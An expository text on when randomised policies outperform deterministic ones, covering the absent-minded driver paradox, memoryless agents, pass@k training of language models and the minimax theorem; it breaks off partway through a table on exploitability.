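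This doesn't contradict the 1994 example, because their policies can prescribe a different action for the same observation at each time step. The agent doesn't remember past observations, but it knows the current time step. In the two-state problem, such a policy can alternate between the two actions and earn at least 8 over a long enough episode, while choosing by a fair coin flip earns 0 on average.

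An agent with a clock never needs randomness in a finite episode. A policy that randomises separately at every time step can make all its random draws before the episode begins, one for each combination of time step and observation. Once the draws are fixed, the policy is deterministic, of the kind van Zuijlen and Antunes study, and some set of draws does at least as well as the average over all sets. This works because each time step occurs only once, so the agent uses each draw at most once. Without a clock, the agent may see the same observation several times in one run and would have to reuse the same draw each time, even where it would do better to act differently on the second visit.

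## The absent-minded driver

The absent-minded driver is the best-known problem in which an agent without a clock or a memory meets the same observation twice. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man who sits in a bar planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4. The first leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0. If he passes both, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this while he is in the bar.

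The driver has only two deterministic policies, and neither gets him home. Leaving at every exit gives a reward of 0, and always driving on gives a reward of 1.

Let p be the probability that he drives on at each exit. He then leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². His expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

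The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3. At this p, the driver gets home on 2/9 of his trips, reaches the motel on 4/9 and ends up in the disastrous area on 1/3.

Randomising is worthwhile here only because home is so much better than the motel. If home were worth b instead of 4, the slope at p = 1 would be 2 − b, so the driver would do best to drive on every time if b were 2 or less.

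The payoffs don't depend on his policy, so the fixed-reward condition holds, but the separate-choice condition fails because he can't tell the exits apart. If he could, he would drive on at the first and leave at the second, earning 4. Tying a knot in his handkerchief after the first exit would also let him earn 4, but Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such aids by assumption.

### One toss or a toss at every exit

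Suppose the driver tosses a coin in the bar instead. On heads he will always drive on, and on tails he will always leave. If heads has probability q, his expected payoff is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which is never more than 1. This is the averaging argument again, applied to two complete plans. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, his expected payoff is 1.25, because a quarter of the time he drives on at the first exit and leaves at the second.

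In game theory, a mixed strategy is a random choice among complete plans, while a behavioural strategy draws a new action at each decision, as a stochastic policy does. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall, who never forgets what he did or knew, can produce the same outcome probabilities with either kind of strategy.

For the driver, the equivalence fails in both directions. A toss in the bar can never get him home, but any p strictly between 0 and 1 sometimes does. A fair toss in the bar leads him to the disastrous area half the time and to the motel half the time. No value of p can do that, because he avoids home only if p is 0 or 1, and then he always ends up in the same place.

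Not all forgetting makes randomness useful. Suppose someone chooses left or right, forgets which, and then makes a second choice that she knows to be the second. She earns 1 if the two match. They always match if a single coin toss beforehand decides both, but only half the time if she tosses a fair coin for each, so Kuhn's equivalence fails here too. But she can also earn 1 without a coin by choosing left both times.

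A behavioural strategy can beat every deterministic policy only if the agent can face the same situation twice in one run without being able to tell the visits apart. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness and credit Isbell with proving the result in 1957. In their version of the proof, a run without absentmindedness uses the action probabilities for any one situation at most once. If everything else is held fixed, the expected payoff is then a weighted average over the actions in that situation, so switching to the best action loses nothing. Repeating this for every situation gives a deterministic policy at least as good as the original. With absentmindedness, some run requires different actions on different visits to the same situation. If only that run has a positive payoff and all others give 0, every deterministic policy gets 0, while a policy that gives every action some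 probability gets more on average.

### The driver reconsiders

There is little disagreement about the arithmetic in the bar. The dispute is about what the driver should think once he reaches an exit.

Suppose he has no coin and plans to drive on every time. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him past both. Leaving now would give him 0 or 4, an average of 2, which is better than the motel. He always knew that he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed, yet he now wants to abandon the plan. If he then reasons that he would have left at the first exit too, he must still be at the first exit, so he should drive on.

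A coin doesn't remove the problem. If he drives on with probability 2/3, then over many trips he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first. On finding himself at an exit, he therefore believes with probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 that it is the first. Piccione and Rubinstein let him choose a new p for this exit and for any exit still ahead, which gives an expected payoff of

(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

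This is 1.6 at the planned p = 2/3 but 1.8 at p = 1/3, so he now prefers 1/3.

Switching would not bring the driver this improvement, because he reasons the same way at both exits. He would already have switched at the first, and a policy with p = 1/3 averages only 1 per trip. At p = 1/3, he now believes he is at the first exit with probability 3/4, so he prefers p = 1/2. The only policy he would never want to switch from is p = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein call the only time-consistent strategy. It averages about 1.19 per trip, less than the 4/3 of the plan he made in the bar.

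Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is "no paradox or inconsistency". Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a response to their critics, quote the central claim, which is that at an intersection the driver can determine his action "only there, and not at the other intersection". He should therefore take his behaviour at the other exit as given. With p = 2/3 and a belief of 3/5, his two options are worth

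- leaving now: (3/5) × 0 + (2/5) × 4 = 1.6,
- driving on now: (3/5) × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + (2/5) × 1 = 1.6.

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to deviate from his plan.

For any p, driving on is worth (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving. The numerator is the slope of the payoff he calculated in the bar, and the denominator is the average number of exits he reaches per trip, so the advantage is zero exactly when the slope is zero. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues prove the general version of this relation in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023).

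### One choice or all of them

Piccione and Rubinstein's original paper already contained the calculation with 1.6 on both sides, which they developed after discussions with Aumann and Roger Myerson. They dispute only the claim that this is the one legitimate way for the driver to reason.

The argument for Aumann and colleagues' view is that the driver can act only at the exit in front of him. The other exit is either behind him, where he can change nothing, or ahead, where he will have forgotten whatever he decides now. He can therefore coordinate his two choices only in the bar. This matches the story, in which he remembers his plan but nothing that happens on the road.

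Piccione and Rubinstein answer that the driver is one man who faces identical circumstances twice. If he finds a good reason to leave now, he will presumably find the same reason next time, so it is odd for him to treat a change of mind as a single event. They also construct a case in which he does control his later behaviour. A program computes the probability with which he should drive on at each exit. He can then type Y to carry out its answer, or N to replace it with a program that uses some other fixed probability from then on. A rational driver should presumably always accept the output of a program that computes rational behaviour. But if the program's answer is 2/3 and the alternative is 1/3, typing N seems to be worth 1.8 and typing Y only 1.6.

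The figure of 1.8 is correct only if he typed Y at any earlier exit. A driver whose rule is to type N does so at the first exit, never sees the question again, and averages 1. The case shows that control over the future is possible, but N looks attractive only because he holds his past answer fixed while letting his future behaviour vary.

The test that Aumann and colleagues propose also has weaknesses. Wei Dai's essay *The Absent-Minded Driver*, which has the same title as their paper, points out that no policy passes the test if the driver cannot randomise. If he always drives on, leaving once would raise his expected payoff from 1 to 2. If he always leaves, he must be at the first exit, and driving on once would raise his payoff from 0 to 4. His best plan is still to always drive on, but he would want to deviate from it at every exit.

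A policy can also be bad even though no single deviation improves it. In a simplified version of a game that Tewolde and colleagues analyse, a position with three actions, L, C and R, can come up twice. The player earns 5 for taking L and then R, and nothing otherwise. If she always takes C, she earns nothing, and changing a single choice would still earn nothing. Choosing between L and R with a fair coin each time would earn 1.25 on average.

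Wei Dai asks why the driver should not just remember or recompute the plan from the bar and carry it out. Piccione and Rubinstein also call commitment to that plan "obviously the normative rule", although they say they remain confused about how to resolve the paradox. So the two sides largely agree on the policy to adopt in advance, but disagree about how the driver could justify it to himself on the road.

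### What the driver should believe

Part of the difficulty lies in the belief of 3/5. In their response, Piccione and Rubinstein report Grove and Halpern's observation that the driver values his trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 at an exit, where he would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop, even though he was certain to reach an exit. A commenter on Wei Dai's essay explains this well by noting that the calculation at the exit counts a trip past both exits twice, although the trip pays only once. Choosing p to maximise this average over visits gives about 0.53, again worse than the original plan.

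The change in belief doesn't depend on the driver making any choices. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) replaces him with a passenger in a car that leaves the highway at each exit with probability 1/2. Before the trip, the chance that the car leaves at the first exit is 1/2. If the passenger notices an exit and judges by frequency, he believes he is at the first with probability 2/3, so the chance he gives to the car leaving at the first exit falls to 1/3. His belief changes even though he already knew that he would notice an exit.

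Alternatively, the driver can weigh whole trips by their probability, however many exits each contains. Beliefs formed this way can lose the driver money. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a traveller sent with equal probability down a route with one stop or a route with two indistinguishable stops. At each stop, someone offers a bet that pays $1.10 on the one-stop route and loses $1 on the other. A traveller who gives each route a probability of one half accepts every time, and either wins $1.10 or loses $2.

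The traveller loses money because he considers each bet separately. If he recognised that accepting once means accepting at every stop, he would expect to lose 45 cents on average and refuse. Tewolde and colleagues therefore treat beliefs and decision rules as pairs. They pair causal decision theory, on which a choice now changes nothing at other visits, with counting visits, which is how Aumann and colleagues reason. They pair evidential decision theory, on which a choice now is evidence of the same choice at every other visit, with weighing whole trips. The driver always reaches at least one exit, so this second pair again gives him an expected payoff of 4p − 3p², which is highest at p = 2/3. In every problem of this kind, the best plan made in advance passes the test set by each pair. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points to further work on which pairs protect an agent from sure losses.

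The driver prefers 1/3 because he counts visits but applies his change of mind only to the future, a combination that belongs to neither pair.

| How the driver reasons at an exit | Probability of driving on | Average payoff per trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps to the plan, or reconsiders only the present choice | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| Maximises the average over visits | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| Revises for this exit and later ones until he no longer wants to change | 0.444 | 1.185 |
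| Revises once for this exit and later ones | 0.333 | 1.000 |

Other replies reach 2/3 by changing the model. Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first exit, so the calculation is the same as in the bar. Gilboa replaces him with two agents, either of whom may have to act first, and 2/3 is the only solution in which both behave alike. In another solution, one agent always leaves and the other always drives on. This gives an average payoff of 2, but a single driver who cannot tell the exits apart cannot carry it out.

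### One probability used more than once

The return in the earlier example with the box also contained a product, pq, but p and q belonged to different decisions, so the agent could set each to 0 or 1 without lowering the return. If the driver could tell the exits apart, his payoff would have the same form, 4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂. Because he can't, p₁ and p₂ must be equal, and the payoff becomes a curve that can peak at a probability between 0 and 1. The two-state problem with hidden states has a curved average reward for the same reason.

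When the driver makes more decisions, the expected payoff contains higher powers of p, the probability of continuing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three decisions, in which leaving at the third gives a payoff of 10, never leaving gives 1 and leaving earlier gives 0. The expected payoff is 10p² − 9p³, which has a maximum of about 1.83 at p = 20/27, or about 0.74. The best deterministic policy is never to leave, which earns 1.

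In general, the expected payoff is a polynomial in the action probabilities, and its degree is at most the number of decisions in a run. Conversely, maximising any polynomial over sets of probabilities is equivalent to solving some decision problem with forgetting, a theorem that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues credit partly to *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020). Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard in general, and in the 2026 experiments a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer failed on all but tiny examples. Methods that follow the slope could handle much larger problems, but they guarantee only a policy that passes the test of Aumann and colleagues. Such a policy may be far from the best, as the game with L, C and R shows.

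Such problems can arise without a forgetful person. Isbell interpreted the decision maker as an organisation whose members share a goal and must follow simple common instructions. The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues gives a modern example, a recommendation program that runs on many phones and whose copies cannot communicate during the day. Its designers want to learn which content people like. A policy that randomises on each phone tries many things at once, while a deterministic policy would show everyone the same thing and teach the designers little. If the designers could give each phone its own instructions in advance, they could assign the content deliberately and would not need randomness.

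## Several attempts at one problem without memory of earlier attempts

Separate conversations with a language model, like the copies of the recommendation program, cannot communicate. If someone sends a model the same question several times, each attempt starts from the same prompt with no record of the others. Programmers often use models this way when a computer can check the answers, for instance by running tests on code. They sample k answers independently and count the question as solved if at least one is right. Researchers call the probability of solving it pass@k. If each answer is right with probability p, all k are wrong with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single answer.

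### From one attempt to two

Suppose a question has two candidate answers. As far as the model can tell, the first is right with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. Let q be the probability that the model gives the first answer.

With one attempt, the probability of success is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q. This rises linearly with q, so the model should always give the first answer (q = 1), which succeeds with probability 0.70. Setting q to 0.7 to match the odds lowers the probability of success to 0.58. The model's uncertainty about the right answer is therefore not by itself a reason to randomise.

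With two attempts, the model fails only if both miss. When the first answer is right, this happens with probability (1 − q)², and when the second is right, with probability q². The probability of success is therefore

1 − 0.7(1 − q)² − 0.3q².

The probability of success over two attempts has slope 1.4(1 − q) − 0.6q, where q is the probability that the model gives the first answer on each attempt. The slope is zero at q = 0.7, where the model succeeds with probability 0.79. If the model always gives the first answer, it succeeds with probability 0.70, because the second attempt repeats the first.

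For k attempts, the probability of success is 1 − 0.7(1 − q)ᵏ − 0.3qᵏ. When k is at least 2, this is highest where the odds q/(1 − q) equal 7/3 raised to the power 1/(k − 1).

| Attempts | Best q | Success with best q | Accuracy of one answer at that q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.790 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.604 | 0.890 | 0.542 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.944 | 0.528 |
| 8 | 0.530 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

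As k grows, the best policy approaches a fair coin, and each individual answer becomes less reliable. Matching the odds happens to be best for two attempts because there are only two candidates. If three answers are right with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best policy for two attempts gives them with probabilities of about 0.61, 0.35 and 0.03.

The fixed-reward condition holds if we treat the whole set of k answers as the outcome, since a set that contains the right answer always earns 1. The separate-choice condition fails because every attempt must use the same q, as the driver did at both exits.

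Numbering the attempts removes the need for randomness. If the prompt includes the attempt's number, the model can give the first answer on attempt 1 and the second on attempt 2, which succeeds with probability 1.0. It doesn't need to know what the other attempt produced or whether it was right. In the example with three answers, two numbered attempts can cover the two most likely answers and succeed with probability 0.8, while the best policy without numbering reaches about 0.61.

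Randomness is also unnecessary when the model has enough information to determine the right answer. If the first answer is right and the model gives it with probability q on each of k attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, which is highest at q = 1 for every k.

### New problems as hidden information

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, used a similar argument to explain why agents that do well in training often fail on new problems. An agent may see everything about a new problem and still not know what to do, because its training data fit several possible environments. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means due to limited knowledge. Each episode takes place in one environment drawn from the agent's beliefs, and the agent doesn't observe which one. If those beliefs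 start from a correct prior, the expected return in this POMDP equals the expected return on new problems.

Ghosh and colleagues' main illustration uses FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. A wrong guess reduces the reward by 1 and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times, while a right guess ends the episode. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with deep Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. The agent learned to always give the same label for a given picture, which is optimal if the label is right. When it mislabelled a new picture, it repeated the wrong label until it ran out of guesses.

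They compared this agent with two others. One guessed at random after a first miss, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well on the training pictures, but the agent that repeated its guess did worse than the other two on new ones.

An agent with memory does best by trying the labels from most to least likely, which is a deterministic policy. If the agent gets only one guess, the best policy is also deterministic and picks the most likely label. A memoryless agent with unlimited guesses should randomise. If it guesses the right label with probability π each time, it needs 1/π guesses on average. Ghosh and colleagues show that its best policy gives each label a probability proportional to the square root of that label's chance of being right.

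For two labels that are correct with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, this means guessing the first with probability 0.604. The agent then makes 0.92 wrong guesses on average, compared with 1 if it guesses the first with probability 0.7 and 0.3 if it remembers its first guess. An agent that always guesses the first label makes 20 wrong guesses in 30% of episodes, an average of 6 per episode.

Randomness also has to be in the right place, as another of their examples shows. An agent starts at the top of a binary tree and goes left or right at each level. The goal is either the leftmost or the rightmost position at the bottom, with equal probability, and a miss sends the agent back to the top. A deterministic memoryless policy follows the same path every time, so it can reach at most one of the two possible goals. The best memoryless policy chooses left or right with equal probability at the top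 and then keeps going in the same direction, so it tries each goal half the time.

Suppose instead that the agent tosses a coin at the top and then turns the wrong way with probability 0.1 at every lower level. With a discount factor of 0.99 per move, their formulas give these returns:

| Policy | Tree with 10 levels | Tree with 50 levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always left | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Coin at the top, then straight on | 0.83 | 0.43 |
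| Coin at the top, then 10% wrong turns | 0.65 | 0.004 |
| Coin at every level | 0.009 | almost 0 |

The policy with wrong turns still beats the deterministic one in the shallow tree, but in the deep tree it almost never reaches either goal. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a warning about entropy bonuses, which reward randomness whether or not the agent is uncertain. But their proof covers only policies with at least a fixed amount of randomness in every state, and a small bonus need not produce such a policy.

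They also tested a method that trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. On new levels, it scored higher than PPO (a standard training method) with an entropy bonus in three of four video games and matched it in the fourth. This supports their account, although four policies only crudely approximate everything an agent might believe about a new level.

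*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) has since made repeated attempts part of the training objective. This objective, ReMax, is the expected reward of the best of M draws, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about what each action is worth. The paper's first example is like the one above, with chances of 0.75 and 0.25. The optimal policy there is deterministic for one draw and stochastic for two or more.

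The size of the possible rewards matters too. In another of their examples, one action is always worth 2, while a second is worth 1 on average but may be worth much more. If the second action is worth 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, the best policy for two draws chooses it about 31% of the time. The best policy for one draw would never choose it.

Nishimori and colleagues find that when the rewards are known and fixed, the optimal policy is deterministic for any number of draws. But the objective becomes flatter near the optimum as the number of draws grows, so training takes longer to remove the remaining randomness. In experiments on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, their method outperformed PPO with an entropy bonus and kept the policy more random. It worked best with 1.2 to 1.4 draws, since their formula allows fractional values.

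### Training language models on pass@k

Ordinary training with verifiable rewards scores each answer separately, so it maximises pass@1. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train on pass@k instead. For each question they sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the right ones, c. An unbiased estimate of pass@k is then

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no right answer.

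To turn this into a training signal, the method changes the reward of each answer. A right answer gets k/n, and a wrong answer gets k/n times the probability that k − 1 of the other answers, chosen at random, include a right one. With n = 4 and k = 2, a right answer gets 1/2. A wrong answer gets 1/6 if one of the four answers is right, 1/3 if two are right and 1/2 if three are right.

The gap between the two rewards pushes the model towards right answers. It falls from 1/3 to 1/6 to 0 as the number of right answers grows from one to three. Once three of the four are right, every pair contains a right answer, so making the fourth right would not raise the estimate. In ordinary training, the gap stays the same however many answers are right.

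Walder and Karkhanis trained two open models, Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, on mathematics, code and the easier puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. They used a refined version of the reward with less random noise. The table gives their percentage scores on problems not used in training.

| Model and task | Pass@1, trained with k = 1 | Pass@1, trained with k = 8 | Pass@16, trained with k = 1 | Pass@16, trained with k = 8 |
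| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, mathematics | 22.2 | 20.7 | 42.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama, mathematics | 51.2 | 48.6 | 56.8 | 61.9 |
| Gemma, code | 37.7 | 35.8 | 61.0 | 71.9 |
| Llama, code | 67.4 | 63.6 | 72.8 | 79.3 |
| Gemma, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 | 26.7 | 8.2 | 44.5 |
| Llama, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.3 | 29.7 | 8.0 | 43.1 |

On mathematics and code, training for eight attempts raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 percentage points and lowered pass@1 by 2 to 4. On ARC-AGI-1 it raised both by a wide margin, while ordinary training stalled, probably because the models rarely found a right answer to learn from. In mathematics, training for more attempts also kept the policy's entropy higher, and the model solved more of the problems at least once.

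These results are averages of three runs, so small differences may be noise. When attempts are independent, each one should add no more than the one before. But for Llama trained on code with k = 1, the second attempt added 0.07 points and the third and fourth added almost 0.9 each. The standard errors of about 0.7 points are large enough to explain this.

The loss in pass@1 is avoidable. When Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1, the model kept higher pass@k for every k above 1 and lost nothing at k = 1.

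Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, also tried training in two stages. Their pass@k training gives every answer in a group of k the highest reward in that group, then averages over all possible groups. With k = 8, it gives the most weight to questions the model gets right a quarter of the time, whereas ordinary training gives the most weight to those it gets right half the time. Entropy fell to a low level under ordinary training but stayed fairly high under pass@k training, and rose after about 200 steps.

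Their results on Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, are for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5:

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| On pass@1 | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| On pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| On pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that pass@k training doesn't harm pass@1. This is true of the smaller model, but the larger one lost 0.7 points and regained them only in the second stage. The smaller model's large gain in the second stage was uneven, with pass@1 rising from 14.0 to 96.9 on the cryptography puzzles but falling from 14.1 to 10.6 on the sequential puzzles. Part of the overall gain may come from the extra training.

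Higher entropy doesn't prove that the best policy for these training questions is random. If a question has a fixed right answer that the model can learn, always giving that answer maximises pass@k too. Pass@k training may keep more variety because it stops reinforcing answers to a question once the model mostly solves it. Variety helps on questions where the model remains unsure.

### Why accuracy on one attempt can fall

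On a single question with a fixed right answer, pass@1 and pass@k cannot conflict, because any change that raises the pass@1 rate p also raises pass@k, which is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conflict arises between questions. The slope of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, so pass@k training weights each question by this amount. With k = 8, a question the model gets right 10% of the time has 2,187 times the weight of one it gets right 70% of the time.

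The same parameters produce the answers to all questions, so learning to answer a hard question can make the model worse at easier ones. Pass@k training gives little weight to this decline on easier questions. Barakat and colleagues prove that if the average gradients of pass@k and pass@1 are more than a right angle apart, a small enough step of pass@k training raises pass@k and lowers pass@1.

The two-answer example is an extreme case of this if we treat it as many questions that the model can't tell apart. Raising q helps on the 70% of questions where the first answer is right and hurts on the rest. At q = 0.9, a small increase in q raises pass@1 by 0.4 times the increase and lowers pass@2 by the same amount.

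### Objections to pass@k as a target

Most people who ask a model a question see only one answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, therefore treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of what the model can solve with repeated tries. It warns against switching between them to make a result look better. Even when a model can try repeatedly, someone has to pick out the right answer. Barakat and colleagues note that many applications lack a reliable checker for every question or have too little time or money for many attempts.

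Pass@k can also reward guessing. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has a pass@8 of 99.6%. For this reason, *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains models on electronic health records, uses a stricter version of the measure for tasks with a fixed set of labels.

With many attempts, pass@k stops distinguishing good accuracy from poor. If a model gets a question right one time in eight, its pass@256 is almost exactly 1. According to *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), further training on such questions therefore adds nothing to pass@256 but still makes the policy less varied.

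*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) also points out that, as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest. The first has a pass@256 of almost 1 and the second only 0.9, although the second is 18 times as accurate on a single attempt. The paper proposes measuring the share of problems a model solves with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is one half, the first model scores 0 and the second 0.9.

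*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) still uses pass@k, but reports it at k = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and treats a change in pass@256 as informative only alongside pass@1.

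## Matching pennies and the minimax theorem

In the cases so far, an agent needed randomness because it had to use the same action probabilities in several situations or on several attempts. A player who makes a single choice and knows all the rules can also need randomness if an opponent benefits from guessing that choice.

Matching pennies is the simplest game of this kind. Two players, Row and Column, each choose heads or tails in secret and then reveal their coins together. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and pays Column 1 if they differ. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. If Row always chooses the same side and Column knows it, Column chooses the other side and wins every time.

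Let p be the probability that Row chooses heads. Her expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if Column chooses heads and 1 − 2p if he chooses tails. Unless p is 1/2, one of these is negative, and if Column knows p, he will choose the side that gives her that payoff. At p = 1/2 both are 0, so Row breaks even on average whatever Column does.

Game theorists call a deterministic choice a pure strategy. When a player chooses only once, a mixed strategy is the same as a stochastic policy.

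### Unequal stakes

Heads and tails are interchangeable in matching pennies, which makes the fair coin an easy guess. Suppose instead that Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left or Right, and Row receives these amounts from Column:

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 3 | −1 |
| Bottom | −1 | 1 |

With a pure strategy, Row can guarantee only −1. If she always plays Top, Column plays Right, and if she always plays Bottom, he plays Left.

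Let p now be the probability that she plays Top. Her expected payoff is

- 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 against Left,
- −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against Right.

As p goes from 0 to 1, the first line rises from −1 to 3 and the second falls from 1 to −1. For each p, Row's worst average payoff is the lower of the two lines. This minimum rises until the lines cross and then falls, so Row does best at the crossing. Setting 4p − 1 equal to 1 − 2p gives p = 1/3, where both lines equal 1/3. If Row plays Top with probability 1/3, she wins at least 1/3 per game on average, even if Column knows p.

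Column can do the same calculation. If he plays Left with probability q, Row expects 4q − 1 from Top and 1 − 2q from Bottom. He wants to minimise the higher of these, which is again lowest where the lines cross, at q = 1/3. Row then expects 1/3 whatever she does. (The two players' probabilities match only because this table is symmetric.) So Row can guarantee herself an average of 1/3, and Column can stop her from getting more.

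Raising Row's prize for playing Top against Left makes her play Top less often. If the prize is a, with a at least 1, her best probability of playing Top is p = 2/(a + 3), which guarantees her an average payoff of (a − 1)/(a + 3). With a prize of 9, she plays Top one time in six and guarantees 2/3. The larger prize makes Left riskier for Column, so Row can play Top less often and still deter him from playing Left.

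### Von Neumann's theorem and Nash's extension

Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the Theory of Parlour Games"), proved that the two players' calculations agree in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies. Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, retraces his reasoning. Von Neumann first asked what would happen if, against the rules, one player knew the other's choice. In the game above, if Column could see Row's choice, he would hold her to −1. If Row could see Column's choice instead, he would do best to play Right, and she would answer with Bottom and get 1. With pure strategies, then, Row can guarantee herself only −1, while Column can only hold her to 1.

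Mixed strategies close the gap. An opponent may then know the probabilities but not which action the player has drawn. The minimax theorem is the equation

max over Row's mixes of (min over Column's mixes of Row's expected payoff) = min over Column's mixes of (max over Row's mixes of Row's expected payoff).

The number on both sides is the value of the game, which is 0 in matching pennies and 1/3 in the game with unequal stakes. Neither player loses anything by announcing an optimal mix in advance.

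According to Kjeldsen, von Neumann's original proof made no use of linear inequalities, and he recognised that connection only later. The usual proof today relies on linear programming, which means maximising or minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Von Stengel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*, gives the two programs. In the example, Row looks for the largest u for which some p satisfies

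4p − 1 ≥ u and 1 − 2p ≥ u,

while Column looks for the smallest v for which some q satisfies

4q − 1 ≤ v and 1 − 2q ≤ v.

A u that Row can guarantee is never larger than a v that Column can guarantee, because if both played those strategies, her payoff would be at least u and at most v. It remains to show that the largest u and the smallest v are equal. Multiply Row's first constraint by 1/3 and her second by 2/3, and add them. The terms with p cancel, leaving

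u ≤ (1/3)(4p − 1) + (2/3)(1 − 2p) = 1/3.

So no choice of p can guarantee more than 1/3. The multipliers 1/3 and 2/3 are Column's optimal probabilities for Left and Right.

Suitable multipliers exist in every such game. This follows from Farkas' lemma: if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some non-negative multipliers combine them into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. Suppose the most that Row can guarantee is u*. Then no mix earns her slightly more than u* against every one of Column's actions, so the inequalities describing such a mix have no solution. The multipliers that produce the contradiction, scaled to add up to 1, give Column a mixed strategy that holds her below that slightly larger amount. The excess over u* can be as small as we like, so in the limit Column can hold her to u*.

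Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, extended the existence result to games with any finite number of players, whose gains need not cancel out. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, meaning that no other strategy would earn more against them. Nash's proof maps each combination of strategies to the set of combinations made up of best responses to it. Each of these sets is convex, and they vary with the original combination in a suitably continuous way. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some combination belongs to its own set, which makes it an equilibrium.

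In two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem, and every equilibrium gives the same payoffs. As Nash noted, equilibria in other games can have different payoffs. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each earns 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. It is also an equilibrium for each driver to choose a side by tossing a fair coin, but then each earns only 1/2 on average. The argument that randomness protects a player therefore applies to games in which the players' interests conflict.

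### Exploitability

A player who misses the equilibrium mix gives the opponent an opening. In a two-player zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a paper on taking advantage of opponents safely, defines it from the other side, as what a best-responding adversary wins beyond its own game value. The two definitions give the same number, since one player's loss is the other's gain. For Row in the game with unequal stakes:

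| Probability of Top | Payoff against Left | Payoff against Right | Worst case | Exploitability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1.333 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.533 |
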